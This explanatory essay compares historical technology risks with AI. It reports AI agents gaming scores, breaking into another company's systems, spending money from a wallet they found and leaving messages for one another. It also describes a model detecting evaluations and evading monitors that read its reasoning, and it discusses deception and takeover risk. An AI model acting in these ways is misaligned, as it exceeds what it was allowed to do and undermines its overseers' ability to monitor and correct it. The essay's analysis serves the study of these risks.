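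It is hard to prove that few people foresaw something, because nobody records the warnings that people did not give. Amodei and colleagues wrote only about accidents, so the fact that they did not mention schools tells us little. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues asked a small panel of European experts in mid-2024 about AI's risks to democratic societies. The panel worried most about concentrated power, disinformation and discrimination, and several members were more concerned about such near-term risks than about distant threats to human existence. These main worries were sensible, but they did not include agents that hack into government websites, which arrived only two years later.

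The speed of AI progress surprised people as well, including the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament.

### What companies have done

Since 2023 the leading companies have published safety frameworks. These typically name dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and set out what the company will do if a model acquires them. The frameworks have had some effect. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Several companies have also added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons, according to *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026).

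Herzog and colleagues also find that companies have often stopped short of restricting models that make money. Each company chooses how far its framework binds it. After the July break-in, safety experts said that OpenAI might already have crossed its own internal red lines (Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). OpenAI did then pause part of its training, keep its largest planned run on hold, cut models off from the live internet during training and tests, and require the kind of monitoring it had left out. In September it said the industry had not solved these problems well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". Amodei has called for a pause in development, and the heads of several rival companies, including OpenAI, have agreed, while others see no need for one.

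### What governments have done

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating AI. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, and legislators added them later. On 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal and less than four after ChatGPT's release, the Commission gained the power to evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Ojanen and colleagues' panel agreed that the law's success would depend more on enforcement than on its wording. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as this month, which would be the first real test of that enforcement.

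The United States has acted faster but less predictably. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. The government has refused to release information about how the framework operates, so outsiders cannot judge whether it improves safety.

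On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of incidents. Australia intends to pass an AI safety law the same year.

Many of these measures may not cover the incidents of 2026, which mostly happened before the models went on sale. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover the incidents. Some lawyers argue that the European act's research exemption excludes them too. The food laws had a similar gap when they protected people who ate butter flavouring but not the workers who breathed it.

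The response lag for reward hacking depends on which warning it is measured from. It is ten years so far from the 2016 paper, because developers have reduced the problem in particular systems but not solved it. OpenAI brought in serious controls two to three months after the first sighting inside the company in late May 2026. The shorter figure is fairer to the staff involved, since the boat in the lagoon harmed nobody and gave little reason for urgent action in 2016. But it leaves out a decade in which the same companies made their models far more capable.

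### Driverless cars

AI has also produced a technology that appears to prevent injuries. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, analysed more than 270 million miles of driving up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which drivers count as comparable, but an error in that choice would have to be very large to reverse it. About 1.25 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so one would expect only about three deaths over the distance Waymo analysed, too few for a reliable comparison.

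Regulators have restricted driverless taxis without waiting for deaths. In October 2023 a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, and California suspended the company's permit 22 days later. On 11 November 2026 the state barred Cruise's rival Waymo from freeways after several Waymo cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It stopped driverless freeway trips across the country but kept its cars running on city streets.

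Officials could act this quickly because a crash is visible, the car's owner is known, and the state issues the permits. Acting quickly can also do harm. If Waymo's cars turn out to be as safe on freeways as they have been on other roads, the ban will cause some injuries by putting passengers back in cars with human drivers.

### Codes prepared for a different threat

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the American government first and have not named the algorithms or published their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

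The weaknesses do not affect the newest American encryption standards, which cryptographers had developed to guard against quantum computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, which nobody then knew how to build, could break the main codes protecting electronic messages. In 2016 the American standards agency asked cryptographers everywhere to propose replacements and to attack one another's proposals. The attacks proved useful in 2022, when two researchers broke one of the remaining candidates in about an hour on an ordinary computer. The agency published the first finished standards in August 2024.

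Those standards took 30 years from Shor's warning, but they were ready before anyone is known to have built a quantum computer that could break the old codes. This precaution also provided some resilience, because the same preparation now helps against a danger the designers had not planned for. Some of this was luck, since the new codes rest on different mathematics and the AI models might have found a flaw in that mathematics instead.

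A standard protects only the systems that use it, and many still run the older algorithms. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to switch faster. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switches forward to the first half of 2027.

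## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the main cases. "Foreseen" means a competent person described the harm before most of the damage occurred. "Misjudged" means people saw a danger but were wrong about how it would work or how large it would be.

| Technology and harm | Early warning | First effective measure | Response lag | Kind of case | How far repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
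| Electric wiring: fires and shocks | 1881 | 1897, national wiring rules | 16 years | Recognised early | Largely |
| Fossil-fuel power stations: warming | 1950s | About 2007, peak of American emissions | About 50 years | Misjudged, then foreseen and ignored | Barely |
| Butter flavouring: lung disease | 1986 (vague), 2000 (clear) | 2002, factory controls | 16 or 2 years | Unforeseen | Largely at that factory; no specific American limit |
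| Saccharin: cancer | 1977 | None needed | – | Feared and absent | Warning label dropped in 2000 |
| DDT: loss of birds | 1946 | 1972, American ban | 26 years | Misjudged | Birds largely recovered |
| Neonicotinoids: loss of bees | 1994 | 1999 in France, 2018 across the EU | 5 to 24 years | Misjudged | Partly |
| Plastic: lasting waste | 1972 | None yet | 54 years so far | Foreseen and ignored | No |
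| Leaded petrol: poisoning | 1922 | 1975, cars needing unleaded petrol | 53 years | Foreseen and ignored | New exposure mostly ended |
| CFCs: ozone loss | 1974 | 1989, Montreal Protocol | 15 years | Unforeseen for 44 years | Slowly recovering |
| Nuclear weapons: arms race | 1944–45 | Late 1980s, cuts in warheads | About 42 years | Foreseen and ignored | Partly; numbers rising again |
| Gene splicing: epidemics | 1973 | None needed | – | Feared and absent | Rules relaxed by the early 1980s |
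| Mirror bacteria: mass infection | 1992 | From 2024, researchers stopped | About 32 years | Not yet known | Nobody has made any |
| AI agents: cheating and break-ins | 2016 | 2026, partial controls | 10 years | Foreseen but not controlled | Partly |
| Chatbots: schoolwork | None found | None shown to work | – | Unforeseen | Size of harm unclear |
| Quantum computers: codebreaking | 1994 | 2024, new standards | 30 years | Foreseen and prepared for | Many systems have yet to switch |

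The failures divide about evenly between management and foresight. In five cases (warming, plastic waste, leaded petrol, nuclear weapons and cheating by AI agents), someone described the harm well, but the people in charge failed to stop it in time. In another five (butter flavouring, DDT, neonicotinoids, CFCs and chatbots in schools), people missed or misjudged the harm. Reclassifying one or two debatable cases could change which kind of failure is more common. People misjudged warming until the 1950s, and the 1972 warning about plastic was much better on how it would accumulate than on what damage it would do.

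The four longest lags all belong to harms that people foresaw. This is partly because the lag starts at the warning, so an earlier warning makes it longer. If a chemist had worked out in 1930 that CFCs destroy ozone, and nothing else had changed, the lag would have been 59 years instead of 15. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that management is the bigger problem.

A fairer measure is how much of the damage came after a warning that a government could have used. All the damage from leaded petrol came after such a warning. Nearly all plastic was made after the 1972 paper, and more than four-fifths of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was emitted after Edward Teller's warning in 1959. American use of DDT, by contrast, peaked a year before biologists published their measurements from Clear Lake. By this measure, poor management has probably done more damage than poor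 foresight.

The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* reaches a similar conclusion about the agency's fourteen cases. In many of them, adequate information existed long before regulators acted, but it did not reach the right people or they discounted it. The agency distinguishes "societal ignorance", when nobody knows about a danger, from "institutional ignorance", when somebody knows but the decision-makers do not. Before 1974, nobody knew that CFCs threatened the ozone layer. But chemical companies learned from rat experiments that vinyl chloride was dangerous before regulators did, and one team at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet weeks before colleagues puzzled over a related outage. A duty to report might have helped in these last two cases, but more research would not have.

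Often nobody did the obvious study. No one tested whether butter flavouring was harmful to inhale, and the Public Health Service never did the long-term research on leaded petrol that its own committee had asked for. The European Environment Agency gives the example of BSE, or mad cow disease, which British vets identified in 1986. The government kept citing the lack of evidence that cows passed the disease to their calves, but researchers did not begin to check until 1989. They eventually found that cows did pass it on.

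The harms that have been hardest to repair come from CFCs, plastic, carbon dioxide and lead, all of which last a long time. Chemists knew from the start that CFCs were unusually stable, and the agency argues that regulators could treat persistence as a warning sign even when nobody can say what the harm will be. This is sensible for a new chemical that will spread through air or water, but it would be a poor rule for everything, because largely harmless materials such as glass also last.

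### Knowledge and control

Collingridge thought that people gain knowledge of a technology as they lose control of it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, by the legal scholar Edward Parson, treats knowledge and control as varying separately from one problem to another. Control includes technical skill, legal authority and political support. People can manage a risk they understand poorly if they have a lot of control over it. Parson finds three kinds of risk that people have tended to manage well and three that they have not. The right-hand column sorts the cases above into his types, though several could fit a different type.

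| Type of risk | Knowledge and control | Parson's examples | Cases above |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Usually managed well* | | | |
| New technology, familiar harm | Good knowledge, ordinary control | Pollutants from burning fuel | Wiring, leaded petrol, codebreaking |
| Precaution built into the system | Weak knowledge, strong control | Nuclear power, airlines | None |
| Danger from research itself | Very weak knowledge, very strong control | Gene splicing, particle colliders | Gene splicing, mirror bacteria |
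| *Usually managed badly* | | | |
| Newly discovered way of doing harm | Both weak at first | Smog, acid rain, ozone loss | DDT, CFCs, neonicotinoids, butter flavouring |
| Harm that depends on how people respond | Both weak | Smartphones, genetic enhancement | Nuclear weapons, plastic waste, chatbots |
| Loosely defined technology | Both weakest | Nanotechnology, synthetic biology, AI | AI agents |

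Even a new engine emits gases that chemists know, so regulators can predict much of the harm without understanding the engine. They often act late, but controls become easier to argue for as traffic grows and filters improve. In aviation and nuclear power, nobody can calculate every way a system might fail, so engineers add several layers of protection. A limited number of skilled organisations run these systems, and hardly anyone argues against safety as a goal.

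People know least about the consequences of research. Before new particle colliders started up, a few physicists worried that smashing heavy nuclei together could set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Nobody could rule this out from experience. But the colliders were few and publicly funded, so there was time and authority to assess the danger first. They ran without destroying the Earth, which Parson admits could mean either that the assessment was sound or that people gambled and were lucky.

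Leaded petrol fits Parson's framework badly. He expects longer delays when the mechanism of harm is newly discovered than when a new technology causes a familiar kind of harm. Yet the United States took 53 years to act on lead, a familiar poison, while governments took 15 years to act on a new theory about ozone. Warming is also hard to place, since he says it does not quite belong with the newly discovered harms.

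One explanation is that his evidence comes mainly from the decades after 1970, when rich countries had environmental laws and agencies to enforce them. For most of lead's 53 years, the country using it had neither. Another explanation is that the lead and coal industries had more to lose than DuPont did over CFCs. Under the framework, that can count as weak control, but "control" is then broad enough to explain almost any failure after the fact. The framework is more useful for identifying what is missing in a particular case than for predicting how long a response will take.

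### The trouble with famous cases

The European Environment Agency's fourteen cases were all missed alarms, and many of the contributors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, for example, who wrote the chapter on CFCs, had helped discover the ozone hole. Such people know their subject, but they may be slow to see why a reasonable official doubted them.

A collection of cases like this one can greatly exaggerate how often people ignore warnings. Suppose that experts correctly warn of 100 harms, and that governments deal with 80 promptly and ignore 20. All 20 failures become famous, but historians write about only 4 of the 80 successes. A reader of those 24 cases would conclude that governments ignore 83 percent of good warnings, when the true figure is 20 percent.

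Successful early action is hard to write about because the harm it prevents never happens. In the early 1970s the United States banned the use of meat from sheep and goats with scrapie, a brain disease related to BSE, in food and animal feed. The European Environment Agency suggests that this may have helped the country avoid BSE, but nobody can identify the people it saved. Harmless inventions are even less memorable. Artificial vanillin, for example, is mentioned in such discussions only because other flavourings caused problems.

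Selection bias also makes foresight look better than it is, because undiscovered harms aren't counted and people remember the warnings that came true.

### Eighty-eight supposed false alarms

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) examined how often governments had made the opposite error of regulating dangers that did not exist. The agency later published a fuller account by Hansen and Tickner.

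They count a case as a false alarm if regulators suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, and later evidence gives at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more on their scale) that the risk did not exist. They searched for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They then compared each claim with reviews by international bodies or, if there were none, with reviews by national agencies or in scientific journals.

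They judged 28 of the 88 to be real risks, including acid rain, and 32 to be undecided, including mobile phones. In 11 cases, such as the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, people had raised an alarm but no government had regulated. In seven, the critics had looked at only one of several dangers. Six involved a trade-off between risks. Nitrites in bacon, for example, can form chemicals that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism.

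The remaining four cases were saccharin, a maize disease that did less damage than expected in 1971, the long American reluctance to allow the irradiation of food, and swine flu. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at an army base and killed one, and the government set out to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme over a link with a rare nerve disease, and the expected epidemic never came.

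The figure of four out of 88 measures how often people who complained about regulation were right. An error rate for regulators would require a list of every precautionary rule, including those nobody complained about. The list of complaints is also incomplete, since it omits the American gene-splicing rules of 1976, which can reasonably be called a false alarm. Two of the four accepted cases concern natural diseases rather than inventions.

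In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) objected that the criteria could classify even nonexistent risks as real. Regulators often assume the worst when they estimate a danger, for example that children swallow contaminated soil. Cox complained that the study took such assumptions as evidence of actual harm, and doubtful statistical associations as proof of cause. On Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance, a group critical of environmental regulation, added that "high confidence" was the researchers' own judgement. It weakened its case by saying that the researchers had listed the MMR vaccine as undecided.

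Cox's objection is reasonable for some entries. The study lists the flavour enhancer MSG as a real risk, although the FDA considers it safe and the complaints mostly concern brief, mild symptoms after large amounts. His objection does not apply to the whole list, because the critics had also dismissed ozone loss and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. But if only ten of the 28 real risks were reclassified as false alarms, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 14. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Their study is good evidence that critics exaggerate the number of false alarms, but it does not give a reliable count.

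False alarms also harm people who are hard to identify. American officials estimated that irradiating only a tenth of the country's poultry could save up to $50 million a year. Someone who gets food poisoning from chicken cannot know that irradiation would have prevented it.

### Counting the benefits

A list of harms leaves out the reasons people wanted these technologies. Global life expectancy rose from about 32 years in 1900 to about 73 in 2023, according to Our World in Data. The share of people living in extreme poverty, as measured by the World Bank, fell from about two-fifths in 1990 to about a tenth in 2022. Electricity, insecticides and sterile plastic all contributed, along with vaccines, clean water and economic growth. Parson agrees that the main effects of innovation are usually good, which is why people adopt it willingly.

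These figures are strong evidence against the view that technology has made people worse off overall. They are weaker evidence that people manage its harms well, because many of the harms were not necessary for the benefits. Cars run without leaded fuel, for example, and refrigerators work without CFCs. Removing a harm can also bring a large benefit. CHE (2013), a network concerned with health and the environment, cites a UN estimate that action on CFCs avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. The objection is stronger when the harm and the benefit have the same source, as with plastic's durability.

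Average gains are also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Suppose a technology lengthens everyone's life by a week each year but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing everyone. If people have 40 years left on average, the expected loss is 40/1,000 of a year, or about 15 days, which is twice the gain. Yet the chance of fifty years passing without the disaster is 95 percent (0.999⁵⁰), and recorded lifespans would increase throughout those years.

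Nuclear weapons are the closest real case. Even if the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year since 1945, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been 44 percent. Parson makes the same point about nuclear power, which he considers a success. A few decades with few deaths may be too short a period to prove that people have controlled the risk of a rare catastrophe, although the many small failures at reactors provide some evidence about how well the safety systems work.

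### Choosing technologies that are cheap to correct

Collingridge thought people would always make mistakes about new technology, and he did not expect forecasting to solve his dilemma. He thought they should choose options that let them recover. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes his definition of a decision that is easy to correct, which is one where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and where the mistake has small costs that they can remove quickly.

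Genus and Stirling argue that a society should keep several technologies in use so that it does not depend on one. It should prefer many small units to a few huge ones, and low fixed costs when nobody knows what a correction would cost. It should also beware of what Collingridge called the "hedging circle", in which energy planners who fear shortages forecast high demand and build large power stations. The plentiful supply then encourages people to use more electricity, which makes the forecast seem right.

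He also wanted more criticism of experts, especially where a few of them dominate a field. He called this the "Kehoe problem", after Ethyl's medical director.

Flexibility usually costs more. Suppose one large plant costs $100 million, and ten small plants that do the same job cost $12 million each. If the project turns out to be a mistake after three small plants are built, the owner has lost $36 million instead of $100 million. If it is not a mistake, the owner pays an extra $20 million. If the probability of a mistake is *p*, the small plants cost 120 − 84*p* million dollars on average, so they are the better choice only if *p* is above about 24 percent.

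Croy mainly objects that, on Collingridge's view, people have no way to estimate *p*. If nobody in 1908 could have foreseen that cars would pollute the air, nobody could have decided how much to spend on monitoring the pollution or on keeping alternatives available. Flexibility can also be a mistake when time is short, as in the search for an AIDS treatment.

Collingridge answered that people can judge a technology's flexibility from the technology itself, without knowing what will go wrong. He is right that some signs of inflexibility, such as a long construction time or a need for special infrastructure, are visible at the start. These signs can show which option would be easier to correct, but not how much extra it is worth paying for that option. Croy proposes a more modest rule, that at least some of the options under development should be easy to correct. If American oil companies had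 been required to keep selling alcohol and benzene blends after 1925, the country could have given up leaded gasoline more cheaply once there was enough evidence of harm.

The remedy of choosing options that are easy to correct suits some of the cases much better than others. At Clear Lake, the authorities could replace DDD with an insecticide that broke down quickly. Governments could stop the production of CFCs but could not remove what was already in the air. With mirror bacteria, the first mistake might be impossible to correct, so the only option that is easy to correct is not to make them.

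Genus and Stirling value Collingridge's emphasis on openness, diversity and reversible decisions, and think later writers have neglected much of his advice. They also find that advice incomplete. He wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but did not explain how to identify them or how they could prevail against powerful interests. At one point he describes a process in which different groups share power and each has a veto. The plastics talks stalled under a similar arrangement, which shows the danger of giving every group a veto.

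Their other concern is that small, reversible steps may be too slow for a problem like climate change, which calls for large changes soon. They reply that small steps can add up to a transformation, but accept that the conflict remains. Solar power eases the conflict somewhat, because a country can add panels a few at a time. Long-distance power lines fit Collingridge's advice less well, because they are expensive, slow to build and meant to last for decades.

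## Whether more advanced AI should be expected to follow the pattern

Past technologies are a fair guide to how companies and governments will behave around more capable AI, but a poor guide to how the AI itself will behave. People were slow to act on lead, coal and plastic because of money, competition and doubt, and all three are present with AI. But no earlier machine could plan or look for a way around a rule, and past mistakes left people alive to correct them. Two common reassurances, that warnings about AI came early and that AI will help people see ahead, are weak. The arguments about speed and irreversibility are stronger, though both depend on things nobody yet knows.

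### Which past technologies AI resembles

AI looks like the kinds of risk that people have managed badly. Some of its failures are new, its effects depend on how people use it, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists it among technologies too loosely defined to control easily. A rule about "AI" may have to cover a hospital's risk score, a chatbot and an agent that writes software. Because one word covers such different things, lawmakers write rules that restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. Parson says researchers easily got around clumsy attempts to ban cloning, for example.

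But a category that broad can't have a single track record, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI is a powerful but ordinary technology, like electricity or the internet, and that people can control it by ordinary means. They compare two uses of AI, driverless cars and social media feeds. After a crash, it is clear whose car was involved, and Cruise fell behind Waymo partly because it lost its permit. Researchers still disagree about how much harm the feeds have done, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. Electricity's harms differed in the same way, since a shock was easier to trace to its cause than global warming was.

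In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens doubts that AI belongs in the same category as electricity. She objects that people who dismiss every prediction of a sudden break because earlier ones failed can never expect a change larger than the last. She is right, but her argument doesn't show that AI will bring a larger change.

AI's big advantage over chemicals is that developers can test it quickly before release. The daughters in the DDT study had to reach middle age before anyone could see the harm, whereas a company can put a model through 10,000 trials, change it and start again. But testing can still miss rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in a million uses, 10,000 trials have a 99 percent chance of missing it, and at a billion uses a day it will happen about 1,000 times each day.

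Tests can also differ from real use in ways nobody notices. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is no help to a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the illness.

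More capable models may also detect when they are being tested. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, found that the model showed more signs of detecting evaluations. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to pollute less during emissions tests, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Developers can also monitor AI in ordinary use and look for deception inside the model. Testing still makes AI easier to manage than DDT was, but this advantage shrinks as models get better at distinguishing tests from ordinary use.

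### When safety pays

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) offers a more useful way to sort the cases, which is to ask when a society produces enough safety. His example of success is the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. After several crashes its sales never recovered, and other manufacturers learned to build safer jets. Passengers bore the danger, everyone could see it, and airlines could buy a different plane. Nielsen calls this feedback a "safety loop".

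The feedback loop fails when the harm is slow or spread out, or when it falls on someone other than the customer. Drivers who bought leaded petrol got a smoother-running engine at once, while children breathed the lead. In such cases people have to create the missing feedback with a law or a treaty.

Both kinds of harm occur with AI. Customers don't want a chatbot that insults them, so companies have a commercial reason to prevent it. They have less reason to prevent harm to strangers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face because of a test, not because of anything Hugging Face had bought. Nielsen adds that the safety customers want may make the rest of the problem worse, because well-behaved products sell and the income pays for more powerful systems. This is plausible. It is a reason not to take a polite chatbot as evidence that its maker has the larger risks under control,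 though it is a poor reason to prefer badly behaved products.

### How fast AI spreads

In the earlier worked example of entrenchment, use doubled every nine years, people noticed the harm after 20 years, and control began after 35, when use had grown about fifteenfold. If use doubled every year with the same delays, it would grow by a factor of 2³⁵, or about 34 billion, which is impossible because the world would run out of users. It makes more sense to measure the delay in doublings. Fifteenfold growth takes 3.9 doublings, so at one doubling a year people would have to notice the harm within 2.2 years and begin controlling it within another 1.7 just to match the slower example.

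Actual growth has been close to yearly doubling. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users two months after its release, and more than a billion people now use AI. The two figures measure slightly different things, but together they suggest a doubling about every 14 months. Three more doublings would include everyone on Earth, so the number of users must soon level off, though each person's use could keep growing.

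The European Union gained its powers over general-purpose models three years and eight months after ChatGPT appeared, just within 3.9 years. But it had begun work on the law before ChatGPT's release. If a harm first appears in 2027, there may be no law already in progress to address it.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that counting users exaggerates the speed of adoption. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. New methods can appear quickly, but firms then have to build products around them, and workers and institutions have to change how they operate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, as it did when factories adopted electric motors.

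The evidence on jobs from 2026 mostly supports them. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, an interview with Mounk, Narayanan said that AI already writes most software code while the number of software engineers is still growing. Writing code is only about a third of the job. People still have to decide what to build, check the result, and take responsibility for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that the argument is much weaker for dangerous uses, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. They also accept that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, some of them built on cheap open models.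 In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had expected the risks to come mainly from the use of AI rather than its development, but most of the incidents OpenAI disclosed in 2026 happened during development and testing.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from harms. For example, they propose AI-assisted security checks for hospitals, schools and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The British agency reported that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, which supports their view that such measures work. But Narayanan and Kapoor also call governments' record on resilience "underwhelming". That is a serious problem for the claim that resilience will be enough, because the claim assumes that governments will pay in advance to prevent a vague future harm, which they often failed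 to do in the older cases.

Slow adoption would also matter less if AI began to improve itself quickly. Narayanan (2026) writes in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI systems building better AI systems. He takes this possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, thinks that if trends continue, superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, but might not.

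### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, built a rocket car and a rocket plane before one of his engines exploded in 1930 and killed him. His apprentice then worked out better safety precautions. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), uses his story to show that clever engineers do kill themselves by mistake. It also shows how engineering normally improves, since Valier's mistake killed one man and somebody else survived to learn from it.

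Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think superhuman AI won't let people correct their failures afterward. They argue that engineers can safely practise only on systems too weak to overpower people. Sooner or later engineers will run a system that is strong enough, and their methods must work on it the first time, because if they fail, nobody will be left to correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even though people have built thousands of bridges, a contractor's first bridge rarely goes to plan.

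The historical record can't refute this argument, because it includes only mistakes that people survived. Parson makes the related point that letting pollution damage grow and then catching up counts as success only if nature is resilient enough not to collapse in the meantime.

The best reply is that AI may become more capable in steps, with a warning at each one. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. In 2026 an OpenAI agent did something similar when it spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online, but nobody shut it down at the time, and OpenAI took about 55 days just to record the Medicare breach.

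The warnings of 2026 had effects. OpenAI paused part of its training. Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports that about 1,337 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help pace the technology's progress. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, according to *AI #185*. Although a bill is only a proposed law, this response was much faster than the one to leaded petrol.

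How much a warning helps depends on how much people learn from it. Suppose the first of ten generations of AI carries a 2 percent chance of an irreversible disaster. If every later generation carries the same risk, the total risk across all ten is about 18 percent. If people learn enough from each generation to halve the risk of the next, the total stays just below 4 percent. These figures are invented, and more capable systems could bring higher risks instead of lower ones.

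A system that hid its aims until it was strong enough to act on them would give no warning. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and they note that AI can help detect it. The agents of 2026 were bad at hiding, since they left messages for one another that OpenAI staff could read. This is some evidence that current systems reveal what they are doing, but little evidence about later ones. The argument from irreversibility therefore holds only as a conditional. If developers build a system that can overpower people, past recoveries from error are no reason to expect another. Other arguments are needed to show whether developers will build such a system and whether it would turn against people.

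### A technology that pursues goals

AI agents look for gaps in their safeguards, whereas plastic doesn't search for a way through a filter and lead dust behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it. oliviahelens calls AI the first technology that can act on the world "with its mind".

The old cases are still relevant because most of what went wrong in them was human. A company will be tempted to delay reporting an embarrassing escape, whether of a gas or an AI agent. But the old cases understate how hard the technology itself could be to control. The closest is insects' resistance to DDT, which evolved without any insect planning it, whereas an AI agent can deliberately try many ways around a barrier in an afternoon.

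Narayanan and Kapoor expected agents trained to maximize a single score over a long period to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. Their example was an OpenAI agent that drove a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. The agents of July 2026 were also trying to maximize a score, but they got into another company's systems.

Agency also has some advantages. Unlike a plastic bag or a pesticide, an AI system can report problems, and developers can train it to behave better. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time it saw a teammate cheat successfully.

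Nielsen thinks people pay too much attention to whether AI will have goals of its own. An obedient system that greatly increased its user's power could be just as dangerous in the hands of a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to obtain weapons capable of killing nearly everyone. If he is right, giving users perfect control over AI would solve only part of the problem.

### Early warnings

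The warnings about AI go back to Turing in 1951, and it is tempting to think that so much notice must help.

Leaded petrol is the obvious counterexample, since the chemist William Mansfield Clark's warning letter did little to speed up the response. But GM's executives never gave comparable warnings about lead, whereas some of the warnings about AI have come from the people building it. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent.

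Yudkowsky and Soares suggest reasons why people who warn about AI keep building it. Some get used to the risk, some are attached to a hopeful plan, and some may not quite believe what they say. Others think somebody else will build it anyway. Elon Musk, who once called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in 2025 that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator. Szilard reasoned similarly about a German atomic bomb.

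The warnings about AI are also much vaguer than Clark's letter about lead. Nielsen gives three reasons why nobody can describe the danger of superhuman AI as precisely. If a person can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence. A convincing description would lead people to block the route, so the prediction would defeat itself, much as Merton described. Anyone who worked out a practical route would hesitate to publish it.

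These are good reasons to expect vague warnings even if the danger is real. But we would also expect vague warnings if the danger were imaginary, so the vagueness is not evidence either way. Early notice has provided time and a few tools, such as the 2016 list of accident problems. It has not made people use them, so it gives little reason to expect AI to be an exception to the pattern.

### Whether AI can improve foresight

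AI may help people foresee the harms of technology, including those of AI itself. Tests of AI forecasting are encouraging, but nearly all of them look only days, weeks or months ahead.

Finding a hidden harm often takes a different skill from estimating the probability of a known one. Molina and Rowland found the threat to the ozone layer by working out the chemistry. AI may be much better at this kind of work. oliviahelens points to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, whose accuracy rose from about 40 percent to about 90 percent. A system that had read all the chemistry literature might have connected refrigerants with ozone before 1974, but only after somebody had worked out how the ozone layer forms.

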